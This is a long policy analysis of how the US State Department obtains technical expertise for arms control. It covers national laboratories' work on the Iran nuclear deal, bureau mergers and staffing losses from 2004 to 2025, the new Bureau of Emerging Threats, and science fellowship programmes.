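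Nine laboratories and nuclear sites contributed, and some of their answers depended on equipment that no foreign ministry owns. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had a secret replica of Iran's nuclear facilities, with centrifuges that Libya had surrendered and others built later. The replica helped them estimate how quickly Iran could produce material for a weapon.

Late in 2014, a computer scientist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory got a call saying that his team had to immediately reassess a proposed layout for Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The team had to determine whether Iran would still be a year away from a bomb's worth of uranium with more than 6,000 working centrifuges. They found that it would, and the final agreement set a lower number of centrifuges.

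The reactor at Arak, then under construction, could have given Iran plutonium, the other main bomb material. Iran proposed a redesign in 2014. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, assessed the plan and refined it so that the new core would produce no pure bomb-grade plutonium. Iran eventually accepted the changes.

Iran wanted to keep its underground enrichment plant at Fordow open, which made the plant a political problem as well as a technical one. Over dinner in Vienna in the summer of 2014, scientists and negotiators discussed turning it into a research centre. One idea was to use its centrifuges to purify rare forms of elements for medicine. In March 2015 the negotiators asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory whether this was possible, and whether Iran could easily switch the remaining equipment back to making nuclear fuel. A team worked from Friday night into Saturday, and the laboratory's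 director, Thom Mason, sent a report to Washington that afternoon.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Laboratory that worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | Just over 5,000 in operation, a cut of two thirds in Iran's installed total; only the oldest model for 10 years | Livermore |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg for 15 years, down from almost 12,000 kg | Moniz credited the laboratories as a group |
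| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material for 15 years | Oak Ridge |
| Arak reactor | No weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation; spent fuel leaves Iran | Argonne |

The Obama administration chose the one-year target, and the scientists worked out which combinations of limits would meet it. When the negotiators announced the outline of the agreement in April 2015, Moniz said that laboratory experts had also developed technical proposals to help "define negotiating positions".

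Most of this account comes from people who had reason to praise the arrangement. Moniz was asking Congress to accept the agreement, and the laboratory directors were describing their own staff. The Arak redesign is stronger evidence because it outlasted American participation. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Hickey (2021) argued that Iran still had an interest in keeping the new design because it was more efficient. Iran would have had to start again somewhere else to recover its plutonium route to a bomb.

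### When lenders have interests of their own

The most serious objection to borrowing expertise is that another department can refuse to lend it. Truthout's *Pentagon Nixed 1998 US Nuclear Scientists Probe of Iranian Program* describes a scientist named Nakhai, who wanted to visit Iran with other American nuclear scientists. They could have lost their security clearances if they went without official approval. The State Department's Iran desk officer told Nakhai that the trip was a good idea but needed the Pentagon's clearance, which the Pentagon refused. The story rests on Nakhai's own recollection. If it is accurate, State lost a chance to learn about Iran's nuclear programme because another department controlled whether the scientists could go.

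Offices that lend expertise can also hold back information. Poblete testified that officials had hidden intelligence from her despite her clearances, and that the intelligence agencies had passed on international organizations' assessments when she needed American ones. She gave no details of a particular case, and she accused INR of political bias in the same testimony. But the verification bureau's managers had made a similar complaint in 2004. They said that neither INR nor the much larger weapons intelligence office under the Director of Central Intelligence gave them enough support, and they built their own intelligence operation. The inspectors doubted that this was necessary, and several of the bureau's staff said they had no training as intelligence analysts. Two complaints about 20 years apart suggest a lasting problem, but officials who want a firmer finding than the analysts will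 support would probably make the same complaints.

An agency may also lend experts because it wants a particular result. In 2015 the Energy Department was negotiating the nuclear terms of the Iran deal, advising on them and vouching for them to Congress. Critics said that Iran would in effect inspect itself at Parchin, a military site with a suspected role in past weapons work. Energy Secretary Moniz convened a "red team" of laboratory experts to look for flaws in the inspection procedure, and reported that the team supported it. The team may well have been right, but its members came from laboratories that Moniz oversaw.

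A diplomat can reduce this risk by consulting two groups of experts. The national laboratories already compete with each other, and during the Iran talks Los Alamos scientists were happy to find flaws in calculations done elsewhere. This competition is a good way to catch mistakes in arithmetic. It is a weaker safeguard against a shared interest, because all the laboratories answered to the same secretary, and it does not correct errors in intelligence that they all used. On Arak, diplomats could also consult work from outside the government. The Arms Control Association's *A Win-Win Solution for Iran’s Arak Reactor* set out technical changes to stop Iran from quickly making enough plutonium for a weapon there. Experts may also disagree, as American agencies did over Iraq's aluminium tubes before the 2003 war, and then the diplomat has to judge between them.

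### What the borrower still has to know

The State Department had its own expert in the Iran talks. James Timbie, a senior adviser at the department from 1983 to 2016, was the lead American expert in the negotiation, according to the Berkley Center's *James Timbie*. Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History* identifies him as a physicist, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James Timbie* lists earlier work on nuclear agreements going back to the SALT talks. The Iran talks are the best example of diplomats borrowing expertise, but they can't show how well diplomats would have managed without a career specialist of their own.

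A diplomat who borrows expertise probably needs less technical training than Timbie had. The diplomat first has to turn a political aim into a question that a laboratory can answer. A centrifuge engineer can't do much with "Is this a good deal?" but can answer "Does this layout keep Iran a year from a bomb?" overnight. The diplomat then has to question the scientists' assumptions and check that their reply covers the whole question. In his public account of the Fordow study, for example, Mason said that purifying elements there was feasible, which answers only half of what the negotiators had asked. They had also asked whether Iran could easily switch the equipment back, which mattered more for security.

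Determined non-specialists can learn much of the technical material. Finer said that the Iranian negotiators often lacked advisers nearby but still mastered the details of nuclear materials and American sanctions, in a language that was not their first. A negotiator without that knowledge may not know what to ask. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* criticized the American envoy in the 2026 talks partly for this.

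Personal connections also helped. In 1999 Moniz had led a small team that rescued the Russian uranium deal, and a State Department colleague on that team later worked on the Iran talks. Jeffrey Hughes, who co-chaired the Energy Department's task force for carrying out the Iran agreement, had served on State's Policy Planning Staff, according to Columbia University (2026). The negotiators also had a president who wanted an agreement and an energy secretary at the table. An official with a routine question about another country's compliance would find it much harder to get a laboratory to work through the weekend.

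## The view that the shortage is of authority, not science

The laboratories' calculations shaped the Iran agreement because a president and an energy secretary wanted them. A scientist's memo has far less effect when no senior official wants it, however good it is. Several former officials think this is the State Department's usual problem. If they are right, adding scientists would mostly produce more good advice that other people overrule.

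Poblete, the former head of the verification bureau, came closest to stating this view outright. At a House hearing in March 2025, Representative Young Kim asked whether the arms control bureau would benefit from more technical or scientific expertise. Poblete answered that it already had what it needed, and complained that policy and messaging experts overwhelmed it. James O'Brien, who led the European bureau under President Biden, opposed the kind of staff cuts she defended, but he also thought the arms control bureaus had the expertise and lacked clear direction. He was less sure that all of their knowledge was current.

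### Regional bureaus, envoys and a small front office

Schwartz and Wier, both former deputy assistant secretaries of state, explain how experts can work in the department and still have little influence. The regional bureaus manage relations with particular countries, while the T family handles subjects such as nonproliferation across all of them. The presidential decision that created the under secretary's post made its holder a senior independent adviser to the president on nuclear issues. They write that in practice the department put regional interests first and sidelined T. O'Brien told the hearing that the European bureau alone produced much more than half the paper that went to the Secretary, which gives a rough measure of the regional bureaus' influence.

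Administrations of both parties have also bypassed T by appointing special envoys to lead important negotiations. Schwartz and Wier say that some of these envoys discounted or ignored advice from T's specialists, but name no envoy or negotiation, so an outsider can't check whether the advice was sound.

According to their staffing figures, the under secretary for arms control had the smallest personal staff of the policy under secretaries in fiscal year 2024. That staff was half the size of the largest, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger. An office that small can't send someone to every meeting where a regional bureau is making its case.

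Schwartz and Wier therefore liked Rubio's plan to give T the counterterrorism and law enforcement bureaus. A foreign government that wants security aid would have to listen when the official who controls the aid raises a nonproliferation problem. They also wanted T to recruit more Foreign Service officers, whose networks dominate the department's decisions. Poblete shared their complaint about the regional bureaus but wanted no Foreign Service officers in the T family, because she thought their skills were better suited elsewhere.

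As an example of a bad decision, Schwartz and Wier cite the removal of three Indian nuclear organizations from the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to those on it. India has nuclear weapons, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and opens only some of its nuclear facilities to international inspection, as civilian sites. It had not offered the three organizations for inspection. On 6 January 2025 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States would soon lift restrictions on Indian nuclear entities, and ten days later the Commerce Department took the three off the list (Arms Control Association 2025). Schwartz and Wier say that the decision damaged global nonproliferation standards and that a more powerful T might have prevented it.

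That is hard to judge from the public record. The announcement came from the White House and the order from Commerce, so a stronger under secretary at State might still have lost. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that keeps the list, said that it had acted after an interagency review and that the change would support American foreign policy objectives. Schwartz held a senior nonproliferation post in the Biden administration and may well have known what T's specialists advised, but the article doesn't include that advice. Biden's advisers may also have understood the objection and decided that closer ties with India mattered more. Governments are entitled to make such choices, and experts can lose an argument without anyone having misjudged the evidence.

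Schwartz and Wier think the real barriers to arms control are Russia and China, which show little interest in negotiating agreements seriously or honoring them. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which oversees the department, made a similar point about China in *Ranking Member Shaheen Opening Remarks at Hearing on Arms Control*. She argued that by refusing to join talks, Beijing could in effect veto progress with Russia too. Hiring more seismologists would not change that. But much of the department's technical work doesn't need a willing partner. American officials accused China of a nuclear test without its cooperation, and technical mistakes could make such an accusation wrong.

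### The administration's defense of its reorganization

DiNanno made a related argument to the Senate in March 2026. He said that the old arms control and nonproliferation bureaus "were often at odds with each other" and that one assistant secretary, Yeaw, now oversaw their combined work. He also said that the department had failed to anticipate how adversaries could turn new technology into a weapon, and that Rubio had created the Bureau of Emerging Threats "to close this gap". On this account, the department needed clearer responsibilities more than new kinds of people. DiNanno didn't say how many scientists or engineers the new bureau employed.

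As evidence, DiNanno listed what the merged bureau had done in about its first six months. It had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. Visa denials to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025. These figures show that the bureau was busy, but DiNanno gave no figures for agreements under the two old bureaus, and a policy change could have increased visa denials without any merger.

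The claim that there was a gap is also too sweeping. Biden's special envoy had covered AI and quantum computing, and the old arms control bureau was responsible for promoting control of emerging military technologies, including AI. Poblete said the parts of the T family that worked on such threats were small, which is probably closer to the truth. The new arrangement also has an unclear boundary, since DiNanno said Emerging Threats leads on cybersecurity "alongside" the cyber bureau.

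Keith Self, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on Europe, praised the merger for bringing treaty negotiators together with verification staff, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Europe Subcommittee Chairman Self Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026). But at the 2025 hearing where Poblete testified, Self had said that the arms control bureau led nuclear negotiations and had begun as the verification bureau, so the two groups were already together for nuclear treaties, at least.

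In 2000 Congress insisted on a verification bureau separate from the negotiators, partly because negotiators succeed by reaching agreements and so have a reason to play down doubts about whether those agreements can be verified. A single assistant secretary in charge of both groups can settle their disputes quickly, but can also do so by silencing the verification staff. For that reason Poblete, who favored a leaner T family, still urged caution about combining negotiation with verification.

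### What the inspectors found in 2004

Inspectors had made DiNanno's complaint about feuding bureaus more than 20 years earlier. They examined the three bureaus that had taken over ACDA's work between May and August 2004, five years after the merger, and published their findings that December. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) blamed "unclear lines of authority, uneven workload, and unproductive competition" for holding the bureaus back. It praised the staff, some of whom colleagues called national treasures, but said the bureaus usually achieved more separately than together.

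According to the inspectors, this weakened technical advice. The Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook, had no approved text defining each bureau's responsibilities. Bureaus sent the department's leaders competing memos, and staff argued over who "has the ball" on an issue. State then often brought conflicting positions to meetings with other agencies, which reduced its influence. At a 2004 meeting to prepare for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, and foreign delegations had to guess which of them to believe.

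The verification bureau's most important product, the annual compliance report, was late for reasons that had little to do with science. The latest edition, covering 2000 and 2001, had arrived in June 2003. The inspectors heard that the assistant secretary was pursuing too many projects, and they expected other offices to take a long time to approve the next edition.

The same report also contains evidence of a shortage of experts. Officials elsewhere questioned the quality and accuracy of intelligence assessments from the bureau's half-empty technology office. Managers had moved some of the office's staff off subjects they had worked on for years, and the inspectors warned that these employees might leave. The acting director of the nuclear office was someone the bureau had hired as a senior scientific adviser. Poor management was wasting the expertise the department had.

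### What the 2005 merger changed

The inspectors recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and turning the verification bureau into a smaller unit that reported directly to the Secretary. The department carried out the merger in 2005 but enlarged the verification bureau. GAO's *State Department* (2009) compared staffing before and after the merger.

| Measure, all affected bureaus | 2004 | 2008 |
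|---|---|---|
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| Staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Senior executives plus the rank just below | 91 | 100 |
| Staff working directly for assistant secretaries and their deputies | 49 | 37 |

GAO concluded that State could not show the merger had met all its aims, because State had never defined them clearly enough to measure. Some offices were still overworked while others had too little to do. A 2006 review found 14 offices and functions with overlapping missions on subjects such as chemical weapons and bioterrorism. By July 2009 the manual still did not set out the bureaus' responsibilities. After another reorganization, the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* recommended that the two successor bureaus write a joint paper on the limits of their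 work, and the department eventually complied.

One of the offices created in 2005 was supposed to fill a perceived gap in the T family's ability to identify and respond to future threats. Rubio gave the Bureau of Emerging Threats much the same job 20 years later, which suggests that creating a new office does not fill the gap for long. Schwartz and Wier supported the 2025 merger but wrote that funding and support for staff would matter "much more" than whether the bureaus were joined. That qualification puts them closer to advocates of more in-house expertise than their complaint about T's weakness suggests.

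Dean Rust, who later helped write the 2008 paper on the loss of civil servants, agreed with the inspectors that the verification bureau should have a narrower role, but disagreed that the underlying problem was structural. In the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, Rust argued that the lines of authority had become unclear because the other two bureaus were deliberately intruding on the nonproliferation bureau's work. By Rust's account, John Bolton, then the under secretary, could have stopped them but encouraged them because the nonproliferation bureau sometimes disagreed with him. The merger then made things worse. A panel of political appointees looked outside the bureau's career civil servants for the heads of five of the new bureau's 12 offices, including those for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for Iran and North Korea. Many experienced officers left.

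Rust had worked in the nonproliferation bureau and was not neutral about who started the fight, but the account still points to a problem with giving T more power. T had influence when Bolton was under secretary, and a stronger under secretary helps the specialists only if that person wants to hear from them.

### Telling ignored advice from missing advice

Whether the department needs more scientists or more authority is partly a factual question that investigators could check. If it mainly lacks authority, its files should contain sound technical warnings that arrived in time but that a senior official or another bureau overruled or never passed on. If it mainly lacks scientists, the files behind its mistakes should contain no warning, or a warning that was itself wrong. Because the final speech or decision looks the same in both cases, an investigator would need the dated drafts and the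 record of clearances, the approvals that each interested office gives before a paper goes up to the Secretary. Most of that material is internal or classified, but inspectors and congressional committees can ask for it.

Poblete has made the most specific allegations of this kind. She testified that someone had changed assistant secretaries' clearances before papers reached the Secretary's desk, and that department lawyers had reversed agreed findings about Iran's violations of UN Security Council resolutions. If so, documents should exist to prove it, but her testimony included none. As she described it, the dispute over Iran was about legal findings, so it doesn't show that anyone overruled a scientist.

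Even a complete file could be misleading if specialists who expected to lose had stopped writing warnings, or if officials had ignored an office because its past advice was poor. The Science and Technology Adviser did not routinely see policy papers, so a search of them would have found few warnings from that office.

A trial would give better evidence. The department could guarantee an existing technical office a place in the clearance process, without hiring anyone, and count the errors the office catches over a year. Outside specialists would have to review the same papers to see what the office missed. If the office caught most of the errors, the department had been wasting good advice. The department would need better experts if the outsiders found serious mistakes in papers the office had approved. The 2005 merger can't settle the question, because the structure, the leaders and many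 of the staff changed at about the same time.

Authority also helps less where the department has not yet built up any expertise, because there is no technical advice for officials to overrule. The AI verification system that DiNanno promised for the Biological Weapons Convention already has the support of the president and the under secretary, but their authority cannot make it work.

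## How many technical specialists the department has, and what fellows add

State Department staffing records show how many posts the arms control bureaus had and at what rank, but include much less about what the people in those posts had studied. A few small offices have lost most of their staff, but it is harder to establish whether the department as a whole has too few scientists.

ACDA, the separate arms control agency that closed in 1999, had 250 people, according to Norman Wulf's testimony in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009). The State Department had around 19,000. Wulf did not say how many of the 250 were scientists.

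Wulf made the comparison to show how much time a large department uses up. Keeping superiors informed took perhaps 10 percent of Wulf's time as a senior manager at ACDA, and probably 40 percent at State. On those estimates, the time left for the subject itself fell by a third, from 90 percent to 60. A more junior physicist presumably wrote fewer updates, but a department can lose a good deal of expert time this way even if it keeps all its experts.

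### Posts and people after the 2005 merger

The best-documented losses followed the 2005 merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. GAO counted the posts in those two bureaus and the verification bureau before and after the change.

| Posts in the affected bureaus | October 2004 | November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil service | 313 | 307 |
| Foreign Service | 48 | 43 |
| Staff on loan, military personnel and interns | 48 | 44 |
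| Contractors | 30 | 40 |
| Total, including one unassigned post in 2004 | 440 | 434 |

The number of permanent posts barely changed between 2004 and 2008, but many were vacant. GAO put vacancies at 10 percent of civil service posts in 2004 and 17 percent in 2008, while vacant Foreign Service posts rose from 8 to 12. Applying those rates to the table gives about 322 people in permanent posts in 2004 and 286 in 2008, a fall of 11 percent. The number of contractors rose by a third. Some were experienced former employees, so the department had not lost all of their knowledge.

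Officials disagreed at the time about the size of the loss. Andrew Semmel, a political appointee who had served on the panel that carried out the merger, told senators in May 2008 that the new bureau had about 16 percent fewer permanent posts than the two it replaced. One office had shrunk by nearly half. Three weeks later Linda Taglialatela, a senior official in the department's human resources bureau, answered that the department had eliminated no posts in the merger, only moved some to other bureaus.

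GAO's figures partly support both of them. Permanent posts in the merged bureau fell from 278 to 247, or 11 percent, while the verification bureau gained 19. Most of the 31 lost posts had therefore moved, but the two bureaus together still had 12 fewer. Taglialatela also said the department had taken posts from its Washington bureaus to staff the embassies in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the merger may not explain the whole decline.

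Patricia McNerney, then the merged bureau's acting head, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that vacancies had fallen from about 12 percent before the merger to about 8 percent in 2008. GAO found that they had risen, though it counted in different months and included the verification bureau. McNerney also said the bureau had more than 180 civil servants. Five months later, GAO counted 215 civil service posts there. With 180 people in 215 posts, the vacancy rate would be closer to GAO's figure than to McNerney's.

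In fiscal year 2006, just after the merger, 12 percent of the bureau's civil servants retired or left, compared with about 8 percent across the department. If the bureau had about 190 civil servants, an assumption based on the figures above, about 23 left, roughly eight more than at the department's average rate.

They were not spread evenly. The office that oversaw American policy on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, lost 9 of its 14 staff. Officials told GAO that this limited the office's ability to monitor the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps member countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

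Small offices make such losses likely. The bureau had about 180 civil servants in 13 offices, an average of 14 per office. Wulf and colleagues counted six treaties, five export control regimes and three international organizations among its duties. McNerney recalled that when the merger began, just over two full-time posts in the regional affairs office dealt with Iran. She later moved more people there from other offices.

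The merger's staff cuts could be seen as removing waste or as losing expertise. A senior official told GAO approvingly that the merger had reduced the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to 4 in one. Staff for multilateral arms control fell from 28 to 18. The Bush administration wanted few treaties, and inspectors had found that the arms control bureau had too little work, so 22 people may well have been too many in 2005. But Dean Rust complained in the Arms Control Association article that the department had also moved its top career analysts of strategic nuclear weapons to other subjects. Within four years the Obama administration was negotiating New START. Treaty specialists can seem idle between negotiations, but the department can't train replacements in the weeks before the next one.

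These figures don't show how many of the people who left were scientists, because GAO's tables sort staff by service and grade. The department could count qualifications when it wanted to. It told the senators that 67 of the merged bureau's 130 eligible mid-level and senior employees had completed leadership training. On academic training, McNerney described the four people in her own front office. One had a PhD in a subject she did not name, one had a medical degree, one had a master's, and she had a law degree.

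### The strategic stability office in 2019

*US arms control office critically understaffed under Trump, experts say*, Borger's July 2019 Guardian article, describes staff losses at another office of 14, the Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence Affairs, which negotiated nuclear disarmament treaties and put them into effect. Its staff fell to four in the first two and a half years of the Trump administration. The American Conservative's *The Destruction of Arms Control* repeats the figure and blames John Bolton, by then the national security adviser, but it relies on Borger's article and is not a second count.

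The office was losing staff as its work grew. Breaking Defense reported in May 2019 that President Trump had told the department to find a way to bring Russia and China into a new three-way nuclear agreement. China had never accepted such talks, and New START was due to expire in 2021. Four people would have had to prepare to negotiate with a new participant while keeping the existing treaty going.

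About 38 percent of the department's key positions were unfilled that spring, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that tracks presidential nominations. These were senior posts such as assistant secretary and ambassador. Vacancies in them weaken the department in meetings, but are weak evidence of whether it employs enough physicists. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the administration's political appointees seriously lacked expertise, which is also a different complaint from saying that the department has too few career specialists.

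### The July 2025 layoffs

Kimball reports that Rubio's 2025 plan called for cutting US-based staff by 15 percent. According to 1A's *If You Can Keep It* (2026), the department laid off more than 1,350 employees, including Foreign Service officers, in July 2025, after the Supreme Court cleared the way for the administration's cuts. That total covers staff in every subject the department handles and doesn't show how many were technical specialists.

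The department had changed its layoff rules the month before. In a federal layoff, employees compete to keep their jobs with others in the same "competitive area". If that area covers a whole bureau, an experienced specialist whose office closes may be able to claim a post elsewhere in the bureau. Defense One (2025) reported that the department created nearly 800 new areas from its domestic units, which made it easier to remove a particular office or even a particular employee. In a small area, specialists' long service gives them an advantage over only the few other people in it.

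Accounts of who left are more informative than the total. *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), published by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, described the removal of the entire office responsible for multilateral disarmament diplomacy. The Conference on Disarmament and UN disarmament bodies were still meeting, and the article predicted that nobody with the necessary experience would be left to guide American participation.

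A news report reposted by the trade association OAIMA lists senior officials in charge of chemical weapons issues and of multilateral nuclear diplomacy among those affected. In the report, former State Department official Alex Bell said the department had lost important specialists in verification, nuclear tests and efforts to stop states from making more material for bombs.

Bell and the former officials opposed the layoffs, and they named areas of expertise but not how many people worked in them. Still, their accounts agree, and those areas matter. Seven months after the layoffs, the department used the Conference on Disarmament to accuse China of a secret nuclear test. The United States could clearly still use that forum without the office, but it had fewer people of its own who knew both nuclear testing and the Geneva delegations, though that alone does not make the accusation wrong.

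On the same day, the department fired diplomats and other experts from its three-year-old cyber bureau. Cybersecurity Dive reported warnings that this would hinder American efforts to counter Chinese and Russian influence over digital policy. The department also lost most of the AI specialists who had been due to join that bureau, according to the former official who spoke to Nextgov. The official gave no number and did not describe their training. "AI specialist" could mean someone who has tested models for dangerous abilities or someone who has negotiated declarations about them, and the department needs both.

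| Period | What the figure counts | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2008 | People in permanent posts in the arms control bureaus | About 322 to about 286, estimated from GAO's vacancy rates |
| After the 2005 merger | Staff of the office for the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 9 of 14 |
| 2017 to 2019 | Staff of the strategic stability office | 10 of 14 |
| July 2025 | All State Department employees | More than 1,350 laid off |
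| July 2025 | Office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy | The whole office; no headcount reported |

These figures each cover a different group, so they don't show a trend. Staffing has also sometimes recovered after a low. The department had four people on strategic arms talks with Russia after the 2005 merger, but the strategic stability office had 14 staff by 2017. Offices can rebuild when a president wants a treaty, but it takes years, and the new staff have not been through the previous negotiation.

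The best available count of scientists is still the National Research Council's from 2015, which found more than 100 in the defense-related bureaus. That would be nearly three in ten of the 350 permanent posts that GAO found in 2008. The comparison is rough, because the counts are seven years apart and may not cover the same bureaus, but it suggests that the department had a sizable technical staff in the mid-2010s. They had trained mostly for weapons work, and the study did not count people with AI experience.

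### Who works in the Bureau of Emerging Threats

Jacobs reported in *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* that the bureau opened in March 2026 without published staffing figures. A diplomat leads the bureau, and it inherited a division from the cyber bureau, but these facts give little evidence of whether its staff can assess a claim about a frontier AI model.

Jacobs reported that some observers worried about the technical proficiency of an office focused on diplomacy. Small, the Xcape board member, doubted that hiring was the answer and compared bringing a fleet of cybersecurity experts into the State Department to asking a career diplomat to fix a crashed operating system. The comparison is fair if the bureau's job is to repair networks, but it works less well for a bureau that has to tell foreign governments what an AI system can do, since its officials must at least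 be able to spot a weak test.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that conflict in cyberspace and orbit moves faster than diplomacy, and that the bureau will have to keep up. If he is right, the bureau has a stronger case for technical staff of its own, because an official who must answer a foreign ministry by the afternoon may not have time to wait for a national laboratory to reply.

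Whether the bureau can do this depends more on its staff's experience testing AI models than on their number. Ten people who have each spent a year testing models would be more useful here than fifty who have followed AI policy in the news. The department would need to say how many of its staff have run such a test or found a fault in someone else's test, and how recently.

### The fellowship programmes

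Fellows are the quickest way to add people with recent scientific experience. The department set up the Jefferson Science Fellowships in 2003 for tenured or similarly ranked faculty at American institutions, according to the National Academies' *Jefferson Science Fellowships*. Fellows must be US citizens and obtain a security clearance. They spend a year in an office at the State Department or USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, and then return to their universities.

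The scheme has always been small. Taglialatela told senators in 2008 that it usually brought in five to ten professors a year, who could work in any bureau. The State Department and USAID sponsored it, but the administration has since dismantled USAID. The National Academies now say the fellowships are not accepting applications, without explaining why or saying whether the scheme will reopen.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has run policy fellowships since the 1970s, mainly for people with doctorates. Fellows at the State Department stay for a year or two. McNerney said that they often came from places like the national laboratories and that her bureau hosted about 20 percent of the department's fellows, though she did not give the total number. That is a large share for one bureau in a department that also handles health, climate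 and energy, and it suggests that arms control managers wanted more scientists than they had on the permanent staff.

A third scheme, the William C. Foster fellowships, is named after ACDA's first director. It brings university scholars, including physical scientists, into the department's arms control work for a year, with a possible second year. It is the only one of the three that Congress designed specifically for arms control.

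Senator Daniel Akaka, who chaired the 2008 hearings, was troubled by the department's use of temporary staff. An earlier witness had said that the office responsible for nonproliferation had to rely on interns, short-term scholars and retirees, which Akaka found "shocking". McNerney replied that full-time employees did most of the work and that fellows added to it. She said fellows were a resource for colleagues without a scientific background but also needed those colleagues nearby, because people with a deep scientific background do not necessarily know how to bring it into a policy discussion.

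Who pays a fellow also matters, and people argue about this most when the fellow works on AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places technology specialists in federal offices and in Congress, and has had fellows at the State Department. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long believed advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say this lets a private funder with strong views and links to leading AI companies influence policy from inside the government. Horizon says its funders play no part in choosing or placing fellows.

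A diplomat who has to judge a company's claims would probably get more independent advice from a fellow on a foundation grant than from one on leave from the company, though neither is neutral. Going without fellows would not solve this, because a department without AI specialists of its own would probably turn to the companies for the same advice. The department could reduce conflicts of interest by publishing who pays each fellow and by keeping fellows away from decisions that affect their former or future employers. Paying the fellows itself would better protect their independence, but government salaries would limit whom it could attract.

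### How many useful months a fellow gives

A one-year fellow does not provide a year of useful work. The following example compares different ways of filling one desk for six years, or 72 months. The numbers are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- One person follows another without a gap.
- Every newcomer spends three months learning the office and the last month handing over.
- In the good case, the clearance is ready on the first day. In the bad case, a late or inadequate clearance costs another three months.
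- A career specialist may also spend 15 percent of the six years, or about 11 months, in training to keep up with the subject. Fellows arrive up to date and need none.

The bad case happened to the 2004 export control fellow, whose clearance was too low. The 15 percent figure is the training target from the 2015 study, and it is well above what employees received.

A one-year fellow has 12 − 3 − 1 = 8 useful months in the good case and 5 in the bad case. A two-year fellow has 20 or 17, because starting and leaving take the same amount of time as in a one-year term.

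| Who fills the desk for six years | Useful months, clearance ready | Useful months, clearance late |
|---|---|---|
| Six one-year fellows | 48 | 30 |
| Three two-year fellows | 60 | 51 |
| One career specialist, no retraining | 68 | 65 |
| One career specialist, 15 percent of time in training | 57 | 54 |

The largest gain comes from keeping fellows for a second year, which adds 12 useful months over the six years if clearances are ready and 21 if they are late. On these assumptions, a series of two-year fellows provides about as much working time as a career specialist who takes retraining seriously. In a slow-moving subject such as seismology, the specialist needs less retraining and provides more working time than the fellows.

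The result depends heavily on how long newcomers take to learn how the office works. If they need six months, the good case drops to 30 useful months for six one-year fellows and 51 for three two-year fellows, while the career specialist without retraining still provides 65. Six months is not pessimistic, given that newcomers to the Science and Technology Adviser's office had trouble getting policies approved.

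The table also counts all months equally, although experience makes later months more valuable. A career specialist in their fifth year remembers the arguments from the first, knows which laboratory was right last time, and can call the person who did the calculation. A fellow's eighth month is likewise worth more than the fourth, but the fellow leaves soon afterward. However, a professor who was working with the newest AI models a few months ago may immediately notice something that a specialist five years away from research would miss.

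### Staying on, or leaving before the end

Taglialatela told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Jefferson fellows went back to their universities but remained available as consultants for another four to five years. At five to ten new fellows a year, the department would have 20 to 50 former fellows to call on at any time. The true number was probably lower, since both sides have to agree to the arrangement. A consultant who already knows the office and has held a clearance avoids much of the delay in the example above.

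Turning fellows into employees is harder, partly because of the federal education standard for "Foreign Affairs" jobs. Semmel suggested reviving something like the old Foreign Service Reserve, which brought in people with skills that ordinary recruitment missed. McNerney also wanted a somewhat different hiring process for hard-to-find expertise, and more senior posts for specialists to aim for.

Money is another obstacle. Federal agencies could repay up to $10,000 a year of an employee's student loans, to a maximum of $60,000. In fiscal year 2006 the State Department spent more than $4 million on repayments for 869 employees, or about $4,600 each. Taglialatela called this "an incredible incentive for young people". It may have been one for a new graduate choosing between two government agencies, but it would hardly matter to a machine learning researcher with an offer from an AI company.

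The department had more success with schemes that led to permanent jobs. McNerney's bureau recruited through the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which trained recent holders of advanced degrees for government careers. A fifth of that year's fellows applied for a single opening in the bureau. One fellow was about to spend two months at Lawrence Livermore, and a former fellow had served in Beijing and was on assignment to the National Security Council. Management fellows were younger and less expert than Jefferson professors, but the department could expect to benefit from training them for decades. President Trump ordered an end to the programme in 2025.

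The usual objection to fellows is that they leave while they are still needed in a negotiation. The Iran talks show how this could happen. The dinner discussion about Fordow took place in the summer of 2014, and the urgent question went to Oak Ridge in March 2015. A one-year fellow who arrived in September 2013 could have taken part in the discussion but would have been back at a university for six months when the question came. A two-year fellow who started at the same time would still have been there when the parties reached their agreement in July 2015. James Timbie, the department's own lead expert, had been in his job since 1983.

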